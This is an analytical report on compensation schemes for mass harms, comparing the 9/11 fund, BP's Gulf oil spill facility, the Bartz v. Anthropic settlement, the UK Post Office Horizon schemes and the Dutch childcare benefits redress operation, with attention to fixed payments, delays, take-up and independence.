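In 2003, years after most of the urgent awards, the Commission found that it had paid some people twice or too much. An investigation identified $82.9 million in excess awards on about 30,000 claims. Most governments recovered little from the people overpaid, partly because so much time had passed. The Commission deducted some of the money from awards it still owed to governments and wrote off $30.1 million, about 0.26% of what it had awarded to individuals. Gaffey calls this a very low error rate. The rate covers only the excess awards that investigators found and that could not be recovered, and does not account for people whom the Commission wrongly refused or underpaid.

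### Individual awards after September 11th

The United States dealt with far fewer claims after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and could examine each one closely. Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund within two weeks. It was meant to compensate the injured and the families of the dead, and to protect airlines from potentially crippling lawsuits (Insurance Journal, 2004). Claimants gave up their right to sue the airlines and most other possible defendants, and in return did not have to prove negligence.

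Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer with long experience of mass settlements, ran the fund as its special master. His staff published tables that estimated a victim's lost earnings from age, income and family size. They added a standard $250,000 for the victim's suffering and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant, then subtracted life insurance and similar payments. Families could present further evidence at a hearing, and Feinberg conducted more than 900 hearings himself. The awards for deaths, which no court could review, averaged about $2 million and ranged from $250,000 to more than $7 million.

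By June 2004, days before the fund closed, it had received more than 7,000 claims and paid or authorised $5.8 billion, according to Insurance Journal. The final total was about $7 billion. The fund had rejected 1,651 of 4,429 injury claims, or 37%. About 97% of eligible families of the dead took part. Few redress schemes reach that share, but here the authorities knew who had died, and families could expect very large payments.

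Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) in 2011, mainly for people who had fallen ill after exposure to dust and debris from the attacks. It is now much more like a permanent claims office. The fund reports that by the end of 2025 it had received more than 105,000 claims and awarded over $16.8 billion to more than 71,000 people. New claims rose from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 a month in 2025, according to its *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026). After staff assess a claim, quality checks can still delay the award notice by several weeks or more (*VCF Program Statistics*, 2025).

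The reopened fund's fixed budget was too small to pay every claim in full. Townhall's *9/11 Victim Fund Is Almost Depleted. Here's What That Means For Survivors* (2019) reports that by February 2019 the fund had paid $5 billion of its $7.3 billion, with about 19,000 of some 40,000 claims still pending. The special master cut awards on pending claims by half and on later claims by 70%, so two people with the same illness could receive very different amounts because one had applied a few weeks earlier. Congress provided long-term funding that July, and the fund then paid claimants the amounts it had cut.

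### BP's quick payments

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At the Obama administration's suggestion, BP set aside $20 billion for economic claims, according to Courthouse News' *$64 Million More in Oil Spill Claims Paid*. Feinberg ran the new Gulf Coast Claims Facility from August 2010. The US Department of Justice reported that the facility received over a million claims and paid $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months. These figures do not give a success rate, because one claimant could file several claims.

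The facility began with emergency payments. In December 2010 Feinberg offered claimants three ways to continue. They could ask for interim payments and keep their right to sue, or submit documents for a full and final settlement. Under the third option, "quick pay", claimants who had already received an emergency payment could take another $5,000 for a person or $25,000 for a business, within two weeks and without further documents. In exchange, they gave up their right to sue BP and other companies and could make no more claims on the facility (Claims Journal, 2010).

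Feinberg presented quick pay as a service to people who were satisfied with their emergency payment or had no documents to support a larger claim. The attorneys general of Mississippi and other Gulf states urged claimants to consider any final offer carefully, because nobody yet knew how much more damage the spill would cause (Claims Journal's *BP Oil Spill Fund Pays $43 Million in 'Quick Pay' Claims* (2010)). For example, a shrimper might accept $5,000 in December and then have no shrimp to catch the following summer. The option of an interim payment made quick pay less coercive, but only for claimants who could document a loss and wait for a decision.

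For most full settlements, Feinberg doubled the documented loss for 2010 to allow for future losses, then subtracted earlier payments. Claimants could appeal within the facility only if the award was above $250,000, and BP only if it was above $500,000. People with smaller awards who had not signed a release could take their claim to the Coast Guard's oil spill fund or to court.

After complaints about the facility, the Justice Department obtained an independent audit, which found that the facility had underpaid about 7,300 claimants by a total of $64 million. These were about 3% of the claimants it had paid, and the shortfall was about 1% of the money paid. The auditors also found overpayments, which the facility did not try to recover, according to Insurance Journal's *Audit of Gulf Oil Spill Claims Fund Finds $64 Million in Underpayments* (2012). These findings do not show how many people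 settled a larger claim for $5,000.

In 2012 BP and the claimants' lawyers agreed to replace the facility with a settlement programme under a federal court. BP did not admit liability and estimated the cost at $7.8 billion, but the agreement set no upper limit, as Claims Journal (2012) reported. Many businesses could now qualify based on their location and a fall and recovery in revenue, without separate proof that oil had caused their loss. BP later complained that the programme paid businesses that the spill had not harmed, but the courts held BP to its agreement, and the cost far exceeded the original estimate. Court supervision also did not guarantee fast payment, because the settlement set no deadline for issuing payments, according to an October 2017 order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

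### The dispute over Feinberg's funds

Feinberg defended the funds mainly by comparing them with litigation, which could have taken years and left some victims with nothing. People could decline his offers and go to court. But he did not think such funds should become routine. In his book *What Is Life Worth?* (2005), he called the September 11th fund a response to a unique national tragedy. He also argued that any similar future fund should pay the same amount for every death, because adjusting awards for income had caused resentment among families.

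Feinberg's critics doubted that a company's own fund could offer claimants a fair alternative to court. BP paid Feinberg's law firm $850,000 a month at first, while Feinberg described himself as independent. In February 2011 the federal judge Carl Barbier ordered him to stop calling himself or the facility "neutral" or completely "independent" of BP, and to tell claimants that they could consult a lawyer before signing a release. The law professor Linda Mullenix argued in *Prometheus Unbound* (2011) that the facility gave one administrator too much power without supervision by a court or legislature.

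The objection that Feinberg was not independent is much stronger for BP's facility than for the September 11th fund, where the government paid the awards under an Act of Congress and he took no fee. The auditors generally rated BP's facility well for fairness and efficiency, according to Claims Journal, but an administrator can consistently apply rules that favour the company that pays. Claimants needed to know about Feinberg's relationship with BP when deciding whether to sign away their rights, but they learned of it from a court order six months after the facility opened.

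### The Bartz settlement and its list of books

A recent settlement by an AI company was much simpler to administer. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models for downloading pirated books from online libraries such as Library Genesis. The case concerned material for training AI, not harm from an automated decision. A federal judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled 53 objections (Pawlak, 2026, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*).

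Lawyers in the Anthropic settlement listed 482,460 eligible works, and rights holders claimed 440,490 of them, or 91.3%, up from the 54% the lawyers had reported eleven days before the deadline. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) compares the final rate with a typical rate of around 10% in class actions. The 91.3% is a share of works, and one publisher may own thousands, so the share of eligible people who claimed could be quite different.

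Because of the list, authors did not have to prove that Anthropic had copied their books. Nobody had to value each book, because the payment was nearly the same for every work, originally estimated at about $3,000. The administrator mainly had to establish who owned the rights. The court awarded the lawyers $100 million (Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026)), which leaves about $3,180 for each claimed work before other expenses. The Authors Guild notes that no unclaimed money goes back to Anthropic, so the company gains nothing if few people claim.

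The settlement was simple partly because it left many works out. An earlier ruling found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Some were duplicates, and the list included only works that met conditions such as timely US copyright registration. A standard payment is also the same whether a book was a bestseller or out of print. Authors could leave the settlement and sue separately, but valid opt-outs covered only 1,802 works, about 0.4% of the list (Pawlak gives 0.03%, apparently an arithmetic error).

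Even so, authors have had to wait for their money. *Bartz v Anthropic: When to Expect Payments, Next Steps* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the lawyers expected no payments before the end of the year, and a longer wait if anyone appealed. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, so authors will receive about 70% of their payment first and the rest later.

### Which conditions hold for automated decisions

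These facilities could handle claims in bulk because someone had agreed to pay or was required to. Iraq had accepted liability, while BP paid without admitting any. A redress scheme for automated decisions can therefore start before anyone has settled who was to blame, as long as the operator stops disputing blame in each claim. The Post Office and the Australian government were slow to do this.

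Good records are a more promising condition. A computer system normally records whom each decision concerned and when it was made, whereas the UN Commission had to reconstruct a mass flight from bus and ship manifests. But the Commission could check claims against records from thirty governments. A benefits agency or software company may hold the only records of its decisions, and, as with Robodebt and income apportionment, those records may not show which decisions were wrong. The Bartz list was possible because the lawyers could compare the downloaded files with public copyright records.

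Victims' losses are only partly alike. An agency can refund unlawful debts by formula, but the bankruptcies and prison sentences that followed from false figures have no standard value. The UN Commission handled this by paying victims of serious injury a small fixed sum as interim relief and letting those with larger losses claim more in another category, with fuller evidence. A scheme for a faulty algorithm could do the same if it did not make people waive the rest of their claim to get the first payment.

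Money for compensation is fairly secure when a national government made the error, although the reopened September 11th fund shows that legislators can still set aside too little. It is less secure when a private company is responsible, because the company may be unable to pay all the victims. BP's uncapped promise to pay was valuable because BP was very rich, but a small software supplier could go bankrupt after making the same promise.

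Claimants must also know that they were harmed, and this may be the hardest condition for automated decisions to meet. Victims of a faulty program often don't know what happened to them, unlike people who fled Kuwait, lost a relative in the attacks or fished in the Gulf. A facility that waits for applications will miss these victims, however quickly it processes claims.

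## What audits found in the Horizon and other British schemes

Horizon's victims had to claim from schemes that the Post Office and the government set up in stages, and British auditors have since measured how those schemes performed. The National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026) covers seven schemes, four of them for Horizon. The others are for the Windrush generation, for LGBT veterans whom the armed forces dismissed or mistreated, and for health service patients who received contaminated blood, and their families. By February 2026 the government had paid about £3.5 billion through the seven schemes and had up to £11.4 billion still to pay, mostly for infected blood. The auditors did not judge whether the schemes were good value for money, so the harsher criticism comes from MPs and claimants' groups.

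### Four schemes for one computer system

The postmasters' High Court case ended in December 2019 with a settlement of £42.75 million plus legal costs. Most of the £42.75 million went to the company that had financed the litigation. Because the settlement was final, the claimants, who had exposed the scandal, could not use the scheme that the Post Office then opened for other postmasters. That scheme also excluded anyone with a Horizon conviction. The government later added schemes for the people left out.

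| Scheme | Who qualified | Who ran it | Opened | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Postmasters wrongly held liable for shortfalls, neither convicted nor part of the court case | Post Office | May 2020 | £75,000 |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | The 492 members of the court case without convictions | Business department | March 2023 | £75,000 |
| Overturned Convictions Scheme | People whose convictions the courts had quashed, and a few whom the Post Office had prosecuted without success | Post Office | July 2021 | £600,000 |
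| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose convictions legislation quashed in 2024 | Business department | July 2024 | £600,000 |

The Overturned Convictions Scheme had no formal launch. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry traces it to July 2021, when a minister announced interim payments of up to £100,000 after the courts had quashed the convictions of 45 people. Individual appeals were slow, and many convicted postmasters had lost faith in the courts, so in 2024 Parliament quashed convictions as a group. The Overturned Convictions Scheme closed in June 2025, and its unfinished claims moved to a newer scheme.

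### From application to payment

A claimant fills in a form and chooses between the fixed sum and a full assessment. For the fixed sum, the claimant must prove only identity and eligibility. Eligibility is simple to check in the Group Litigation Order scheme, because the department has a list of all 492 people. In the Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme, the Ministry of Justice or its counterpart in Scotland or Northern Ireland first confirms that the legislation quashed the person's conviction.

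For a full assessment, the claimant lists each loss and supports it with evidence such as medical records and tax histories. The Post Office provides information about the branch from its own records, and a forensic accountant may write a report. Assessors then decide whether each loss is more likely than not to have happened. Even in a full assessment, they use tariffs for some kinds of harm. In the Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme, for example, the tariff for a severe personal injury is between £66,920 and £141,240.

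The claimant can accept the resulting offer or challenge it. In the two schemes the department runs, both sides first negotiate, and an independent panel decides any challenge they cannot settle. Shortfall claimants originally had to dispute the offer with the Post Office itself, first in meetings and then in mediation. Since April 2025 they have also been able to appeal to the department.

Legal help varies much more than the procedure does. The department pays a lawyer £30,000 to support a fixed-sum claim over a quashed conviction, and at least £60,000 for a full assessment. Shortfall claimants get £1,200 of funded advice, and more if they challenge their offer. They get this advice only once they have a fully assessed offer to consider, after they have decided which losses to claim and what evidence to send. According to the Committee of Public Accounts' *Government compensation schemes*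 (2026), Shaila Pal, who directs a legal clinic at King's College London, told MPs that awards of around £11,000 without a lawyer can rise to around £80,000 with one. Legal help probably does not explain the whole difference, because people with large losses may be more likely to find a lawyer.

### How officials misjudged the number of claims

The Post Office expected a few hundred Shortfall claims and gave people six months to apply. It had received 2,417 applications by the first deadline, in November 2020. The Post Office could not afford to compensate them all and stopped processing claims until the government agreed to cover the cost. The first offers went out in March 2021, but the scheme did not reopen to new applicants until October 2022.

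By the end of July 2026 it had received 14,609 claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the inquiry had estimated that all the schemes together had far fewer eligible claimants, about 10,000.

The slowest Shortfall settlement took 1,395 working days, or about five and a half years. The scheme had been open only slightly longer than that when the auditors collected their figures in January 2026, so this claimant must have been one of the first to apply. About a fifth of the claims the Post Office had paid took more than a year.

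The department had a list of victims for the Group Litigation Order scheme, so it did not have to find them and knew exactly how many could claim. It still got the timetable wrong. It planned to compensate everyone by August 2024, but ten months after the scheme opened, it had received only 51 complete claims. Officials had underestimated how long the Post Office, which had harmed the claimants and still held the records they needed, would take to supply information about their losses.

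### Two ways to measure the wait

The auditors give two sets of waiting times for the Group Litigation Order scheme. The figures in this table are averages in working days, and a year has about 250 working days.

| Scheme and period measured | Fixed sum | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Group Litigation Order, complete claim to final payment | 24 | 147 |
| Group Litigation Order, registration to final payment | 224 | 521 |
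| Horizon Shortfall, claim to final payment | 95 | 247 |
| Convictions Redress, confirmed eligibility to final payment | 81 | None completed |

The shorter figures for the Group Litigation Order scheme start when the department has a complete claim, with all the evidence it needs, and the longer ones start when the claimant registers. For full assessments the difference is 374 working days, so roughly 70% of the wait came before the claim was complete. Before then, claimants and their lawyers were gathering medical and tax records, commissioning expert reports and waiting for the Post Office. The shorter figure fairly measures how quickly the department handles a complete claim, but the longer one is closer to how long a postmaster waited for the money.

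Fixed-sum claimants needed almost no evidence, yet they too took an average of 200 working days after registering to submit a complete claim. The most likely explanation is that the fixed sum was not introduced until January 2024, when people who had registered at the scheme's opening had already waited ten months.

The department's target has the same late starting point. It aims to make 90% of first offers within 40 working days of receiving a complete claim, and by January 2026 it had done so for 88.9% in the Group Litigation Order scheme. Several claimants' groups told the National Audit Office that this gives an inaccurate picture of the process. The department could come close to its target while people waited two years for their money. But officials told the Committee of Public Accounts that many of the longest claims were slow because claimants found the process distressing and asked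 to pause.

The gap between 24 and 147 days also overstates how much time an average claimant would save by switching to a fixed sum. People with small losses, or losses they cannot prove, have the most reason to take the £75,000. Those who lost far more have reason to refuse it, and their claims would probably take longer under any procedure. Payments after full assessment in the Group Litigation Order scheme averaged £724,262, nearly ten times the fixed sum. A proper test would compare people with similar losses who chose different routes, but nobody has published one.

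The Shortfall figures allow a slightly fairer comparison, because the Post Office separates simple claims from complex ones. Simple fixed-sum claims took 55 working days on average, and simple full assessments took 201. But the two groups still differ, because the Post Office calls a fixed-sum claim complex if the losses lack evidence, and a full assessment complex if it involves a serious category of harm. A fixed sum must save some time, since it removes several steps, but the averages cannot show how much. The averages also exclude claims that were still open.

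Disputes make full assessment take longer. By January 2026, 184 of the 425 people who had finished their Group Litigation Order claims had challenged the first offer. If none of the roughly 37% of claimants who took the fixed sum had challenged an offer, about two-thirds of those who went through full assessment did. Claimants' groups told the auditors that first offers were often much too low, especially in the Shortfall scheme, and that some people ended up with ten times as much after a challenge. The department replied that it expects its valuations to differ from claimants' and that most disputes end in agreement. Without figures for the average increase, it is hard to know how low the first offers were. People with funded lawyers might challenge even a reasonable offer, but first offers do little to speed up a scheme if most people reject them.

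### What changed after the fixed sums

Claims to the Shortfall scheme rose sharply once people could get a fixed sum. The scheme had 4,267 eligible claims at the end of October 2024, more than four years after it opened, and 12,463 fifteen months later. Total payments grew from £124 million in June 2024 to £863 million in January 2026.

The government introduced the fixed sum in March 2024, but postmasters could not apply for it until that September, according to the Post Office (2026). Between October and December, the Post Office sent letters about it to 19,700 potential claimants. The surge in claims began around November and could be due to the money, the simpler form, the letters or all three.

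In the Windrush scheme's first year, new claims fell from around 200 a month to fewer than 50, and an advertising campaign made little difference. Claims rose substantially only after the Home Office lowered the standard of proof in October 2020 and announced larger payments that December. Similarly, the letters to postmasters might have achieved much less if they had offered only another long assessment.

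The £75,000 fixed payment is more than the £58,000 average for fully assessed claims in the Shortfall scheme, which includes claims settled before the fixed sum existed. The government has since topped up earlier settlements to £75,000, at a cost of about £120 million by July 2026, so people who claimed promptly did not lose out. Officials accept that the fixed sum will overpay some claimants, underpay others and attract more fraud. They accept this because it gets money to people sooner.

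Underpayment is the more serious risk for people who were convicted. All 463 claimants whom the Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme had paid by January 2026 had chosen the £600,000 over a full assessment. In the older Overturned Convictions Scheme, 87% took the £600,000, and those who chose a full assessment received £1.41 million on average. They probably chose it because they had lost more, so the others did not necessarily give up about £800,000 each. But some people who took the £600,000 may have lost more than that and been too tired, ill or old to spend years proving it.

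Interim payments remove much of the financial pressure to settle, although they don't spare claimants the effort of continuing. Someone with a quashed conviction receives £200,000 on joining the scheme and another £250,000 on choosing full assessment instead of the fixed sum. Together, these payments equal three-quarters of the fixed sum. A Group Litigation Order claimant who challenges an offer receives enough to bring their total payments to 80% of it. The Post Office can pay Shortfall claimants up to the full amount of an offer they dispute.

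### Who claimed and who did not

Take-up has been highest where officials had a list of victims and invited them to claim. In the Group Litigation Order scheme, 486 of the 492 eligible people had submitted complete claims by July 2026. The Infected Blood scheme's administrators started with people already registered for government support, and by January 2026 about 95% of those they had invited had begun a claim.

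A list of the people affected is not always enough to ensure that they claim. Court records exist for people with Horizon convictions, yet by January 2026 only 67% of an estimated 700 had claimed from the Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme, excluding those who transferred from the older scheme. The department sent 142 follow-up letters to people who had not applied, and 29 of them registered.

Windrush has no such list, so the scheme can receive every claim it expected and still miss many of the people it was meant for. The Home Office had received 11,475 claims by January 2026, between 79% and 100% of the number it expected. But only about a third of the finished claims led to a payment, and more than half came from people who met the basic criteria but received nothing. The Home Office says many of them had suffered no loss that the scheme covers.

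### The bill and Fujitsu's share

The four Horizon schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants by 31 July 2026. The Shortfall scheme accounted for £1,026 million of this, and the department had paid another £17 million through its appeals process. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) put the total above £1.7 billion by late October, with 87% of claims settled.

In January the department expected the schemes to cost £1.8 billion, which now looks too low. In July, 2,349 Shortfall claimants were still waiting for an offer or had not accepted one. Paying each of them another £75,000 would alone add about £176 million and take the total past the estimate.

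The Group Litigation Order scheme stopped accepting applications on 31 July and is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. Wrongly prosecuted postmasters have until the summer of 2027 to apply. The government has promised to resolve the "overwhelming majority" of all Horizon claims by the end of 2026 but would not guarantee to finish them all.

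Taxpayers have been paying for this, although Fujitsu supplied the software. In June 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee urged the company to make an interim payment immediately. Its chair, Liam Byrne, complained that Fujitsu had not said how much it would contribute or when (*Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, Morning Star, 2026). The minister replied in July that the government was seeking a substantial contribution, but that this depended on the Horizon inquiry's second report (*Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation*, Beyond the Vote, 2026). The government has paid postmasters without waiting for Fujitsu's share to be settled.

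### What the inquiry recommended

The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, made 18 recommendations about the Horizon schemes, and the government accepted 17 of them. Ministers had promised "full and fair" redress without defining it, and one recommendation concerned its meaning. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), the inquiry said that claimants should receive what a civil court in England and Wales would award them. Claimants and their lawyers can judge an offer against that standard.

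Another change lets claimants try full assessment without giving up the fixed sum. A claimant in the Shortfall or Horizon Convictions Redress scheme now has three months after the first assessed offer to go back to the fixed sum. A postmaster who asks for full assessment and is offered £50,000 can take £75,000 instead. People who appeal to the independent panel can also keep their earlier offer if the panel proposes less. These protections are fair to people who cannot predict what their claim is worth. But they also give everyone a reason to try full assessment first, which could bring back some of the delay that fixed sums were meant to avoid.

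The government also agreed to fund legal advice for Shortfall appeals, including for people who had already settled for a fixed sum, and to appoint a senior lawyer to oversee the scheme. It kept the scheme open until 31 January 2026, two months longer than the inquiry had proposed, to give vulnerable people more time to apply (Asian Trader). In March 2026 it set out proposals for compensating postmasters' relatives. It is working with the Post Office and Fujitsu on a restorative justice project, in which postmasters have said what they want besides money (Parallel Parliament's *Horizon Family Members Redress Scheme* (2026)).

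### Should a standing body run redress?

The inquiry's most ambitious recommendation was a permanent public body to design and run redress schemes. In 2024, the National Audit Office had asked the government to consider one, along with a central team of experts to advise departments by the end of that year. Its review that year drew 21 lessons from earlier schemes, including that a scheme should be visibly independent of whoever caused the harm and should plan for the possibility that people will need persuading to claim. Two years later, the government still had no central team, only a network of officials who met every eight weeks.

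In September 2026 the Committee of Public Accounts, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, asked the Cabinet Office to report on progress towards an independent body and explain how it would design and fund one. The MPs wanted future schemes to involve victims in the design before launch and agree with them how much evidence claimants must provide. They also wanted operators to have a budget for finding people whose details the authorities already hold, and a plan for victims who miss the deadline. They said claimants should not have to pay for any help they need with the evidence.

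Departments disagreed in their evidence to the committee. The Home Office thought that, on balance, the body that caused the harm should be responsible for redress. The business department said that letting the Post Office run the Shortfall scheme had been a mistake. The Home Office's position makes sense if it means that the responsible body should pay and acknowledge what it did. But a body can pay for redress without deciding the claims. The Shortfall scheme wrongly did the reverse, with the Post Office assessing its own victims' losses while the government covered the cost.

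The Cabinet Office feared that a single organisation could not tailor schemes to different groups of victims, but said it was open-minded and would need persuading. The seven schemes weaken this objection. Different departments built them for very different injuries, yet all seven ended up with fixed sums or tariffs, and most with interim payments. A permanent body could start with these features and adapt the rest. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of healthcare law, told the committee that this could help new schemes begin sooner.

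Infected Blood is the only one of the seven schemes run by an independent body, so it is the nearest thing to a test of whether independence wins claimants over. It has not won over those who answered the committee's survey. Most of them had applied to it, and most called their scheme unfair. One reason may be that its independence is limited. The Infected Blood Compensation Authority decides claims, but the Cabinet Office set the tariffs, and the head of the Haemophilia Society told MPs that officials had designed the scheme without involving victims. The Authority also invites people to claim in stages, and many have had to wait their turn.

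The business department chose to run the Group Litigation Order scheme itself, partly because claimants preferred this to having the Post Office run it, but the results were similarly mixed. Alan Bates, who led the postmasters' campaign, told the committee that the scheme still became very legalistic, and the department now admits it made the scheme too complicated.

The government promised a full statement on the standing body by summer 2026, but it had not appeared when the committee reported in September. The business department had already said that the body was unlikely to exist in time to take over the current schemes. Even if it had existed in 2023, it would have had to wait for the Post Office's records, as the department did, unless Parliament had given it the power to demand them.

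## Dutch and Australian benefits errors: individual assessment and automatic refunds

Dutch and Australian government agencies had made the errors and kept the files, so neither government had to wait for another organisation's records. The Dutch government asked parents to come forward and assessed them one by one, and in December 2026 thousands were still waiting for a decision. Australia used its files to identify people who had repaid unlawful debts and refunded them, mostly within a few months. It left claims for other losses to lawyers and the courts.

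### How the Dutch operation outgrew its estimate

In March 2020 the Dutch government estimated that a little over 20,000 parents might qualify for help, at a cost of about €500 million. Nearly 70,000 applied. By the end of 2025 the benefits office had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, and the government had spent about €6.9 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of the finance ministry's answers to MPs. The ministry expects a final bill of no more than €11.6 billion, about 23 times the original estimate.

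There were roughly twice as many victims as officials had expected, but this explains only a small part of the overrun. Spending was about €158,000 per recognised parent, while the average parent received about €40,400 from the flat payment and full assessment combined. The rest includes debt relief, extra compensation, help from municipalities and administrative costs. Nobody designed the operation as a whole. Ministers kept promising to speed it up and adding schemes, and some parents delayed choosing one in case a better one followed.

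### The €30,000 payment and full assessment

Officials first tried to tailor each award, but the work went very slowly, according to the tax publisher Nextens. In December 2020, a week after the parliamentary committee's damning report, the cabinet promised victims €30,000 each. The junior minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, expected this to be enough for about half of them.

By the first deadline, in February 2021, 25,946 people had applied. Officials were supposed to pay by 1 May after a light check. They accepted nearly 15,500 applicants and paid more than 11,000 of them on time, according to the magazine Linda. Parents whose losses turned out to be smaller than the payment could keep all of it.

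Nearly everyone then had a full assessment, in which officials reviewed the parent's file and heard the parent's account. About 60% of recognised parents received exactly €30,000, so van Huffelen's guess was roughly right. These parents would have received the same amount if nobody had measured their losses. The other 40% received more, and nearly 1,900 parents received over €90,000.

Officials still had good reason to look at every case. About a third of all recognised victims, 14,805 parents, were turned down at the light check and recognised only at full assessment. A quick check is a reasonable way to pay people early, but treating it as final would have excluded all of these parents. Reporting by the newspaper NRC, discussed below, raises the possibility that some of them were not victims.

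By the end of 2025, five years after the Catshuis promise, officials had nearly finished the full assessments, but 8,703 objections to decisions were open. The committee that advises on objections took 21 weeks on average, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the entire decision. Staff also had to black out parts of each parent's file before handing it over, which took 91 days on average in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026.

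Parents can ask a judge to set a deadline when a decision is late. Judges had set 17,937 deadlines by the end of 2025, and the benefits office missed 14,083 of them (79%).

### Debt relief

Creditors could have taken the €30,000 as soon as it arrived, so the government cancelled the parents' debts to public bodies and took over many of their overdue private debts. The ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it had helped 99% of the parents with public debts, and that 99% of those who had asked for help with private debts had received a decision.

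This part of the operation went best, probably because it needed the least judgement. Each debt has a creditor and an amount, and once a parent counts as a victim, officials mostly do not have to establish what caused the debt.

Some debts still ended up in court. One father owed €115,129.53 in child maintenance, and a lower court ordered the state to take over only €12,361.53 of it. The Raad van State (Council of State), the highest court for these disputes, then ordered the state to take over all of it, according to *De Staat moet de kinderalimentatieschuld van een toeslagengedupeerde volledig overnemen* (2026), an article on the opinionated news site Dagelijksestandaard.nl.

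Other parents had missed out on a repayment plan years earlier because officials had labelled them as guilty of intent or gross negligence. Parents who were wrongly labelled can claim a separate payment, but the label could be recorded in any of several old computer systems. The benefits office refused one woman's claim because it had found no such label, and she had no way to check. On 25 November 2026 the court gave an interim ruling in her favour, summarised in the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026). The office need not hand over the whole debt file, but if it finds nothing relevant there, it must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent says about the missing information.

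This is a modest duty, but it would help in any scheme where the organisation that caused the harm also searches the records. When a search finds nothing, the claimant needs to know whether no records exist or nobody looked properly.

### Telling a story or filling in a form

Parents who lost a home, a job or their health can ask for extra compensation after the full assessment. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and 3,300 had finished. Most new applicants choose between two routes.

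At Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation started by Princess Laurentien, a trained volunteer called a "listening writer" talks with the parent several times and writes an account of what happened. An analyst then calculates the harm, and the parent decides whether to sign a settlement with the state. The volunteer's part takes about 15 hours, according to SGH's *Leermonitor* (2026).

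The finance ministry opened its online desk, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), in the winter of 2025–26. Parents use it to enter the losses for which they think the state owes them money. Both routes follow the same principles and use standard amounts. The parent's story can therefore reveal more losses, but it should not change what the state pays for each.

| | SGH | MijnHerstel |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Foundation | Finance ministry |
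| What the parent does | Tells a volunteer what happened | Lists losses online |
| Time to an offer | About three months | About one month |
| Queue before the start | In some regions | None |
| Share of parents who choose it | Four in five | One in five |

These September 2026 figures appear in Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). They may understate the difference in speed. The MP Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, cited a Trouw newspaper report that parents waited 180 days before SGH started on their claims. Adding the three months brings the total to about nine months, compared with one month at MijnHerstel.

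The ministry had hoped that more parents would use MijnHerstel, its faster route. Most chose the slower one, SGH, even though they had already waited for years. Speed is clearly not all they want, but their choice does not show what they value most about SGH. It offers a sympathetic listener, some distance from the government that wronged them, and help in working out what to claim. Parents might also expect a higher award there, or be following a lawyer's advice. Some had less choice than the figures suggest, because in March 2026 MijnHerstel was still closed to parents who had faced relatively low repayment demands and to those whose only award was for being wrongly labelled.

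As with the British fixed sums, the results cannot show which route works better, because people choose their own route. Someone with a long and painful history has more reason to want a listener and would probably need more time on either route. The ministry has set up a satisfaction survey for MijnHerstel, but a good score would show only that the desk suits the people who chose it.

A fairer test would leave the choice with parents. The ministry could pick some of the people in SGH's queue at random, phone them, and offer to guide them through MijnHerstel. It could then compare everyone it had picked, including those who declined, with everyone else in the queue. If the phone calls led many more people to switch, any difference in waiting times, awards or satisfaction would show what the faster route does for people who are open to it. The ministry would still learn little about parents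 who insist on a listener.

### Whether the operation can finish by the end of 2027

The government aims to make an offer to everyone entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, the junior minister now in charge, told parliament in September 2026 that SGH was completing around 300 claims a month and needed to complete at least 675. At 675 a month, SGH would complete about 10,100 claims in the 15 months from October 2026. Completing that many at 300 a month would take until the middle of 2029.

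Judging by SGH's figures, claims seem to get stuck most often while parents are writing their account or before they start. Of the 6,181 parents in the process at the end of July 2026, 2,016 were writing their account, 1,729 had got no further than registration and a first meeting, and 794 were at the calculation stage. About a thousand parents had registered and then taken no further step. SGH had more certified volunteers (7,589) than open claims, so a general shortage of listeners does not seem to be the problem, though many volunteers may be inactive or live in the wrong region.

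Palmen has appointed a task force to speed up the process, and has warned that this may demand more of parents and their lawyers. Cutting the paperwork would be a less damaging way to save time than shortening the conversations, because many parents may have chosen SGH for those conversations. SGH board member Dirk Kiers blamed the route's higher-than-expected cost partly on the ministry, which wants many documents as proof of harm.

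On 2 December 2026 the highest Dutch administrative court concluded that it could not determine a realistic deadline for the benefits office's decisions. The Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) reports that about 16,000 parents were waiting for a decision on their actual losses, and that the office could not say how long a claim generally takes. The office had also just added another route, which calculates each loss precisely instead of using standard amounts.

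The judges therefore fell back on the statutory two weeks, while admitting that this is unrealistic. They also set the penalty for missing the deadline at zero until 3 June 2027, because penalties were not making the office faster and had become counterproductive. A lower court had disagreed in July. Parents can now win a case about a late decision but receive a deadline that the office is expected to miss, and they get no money if it does. The judges acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with parents' right to effective legal protection.

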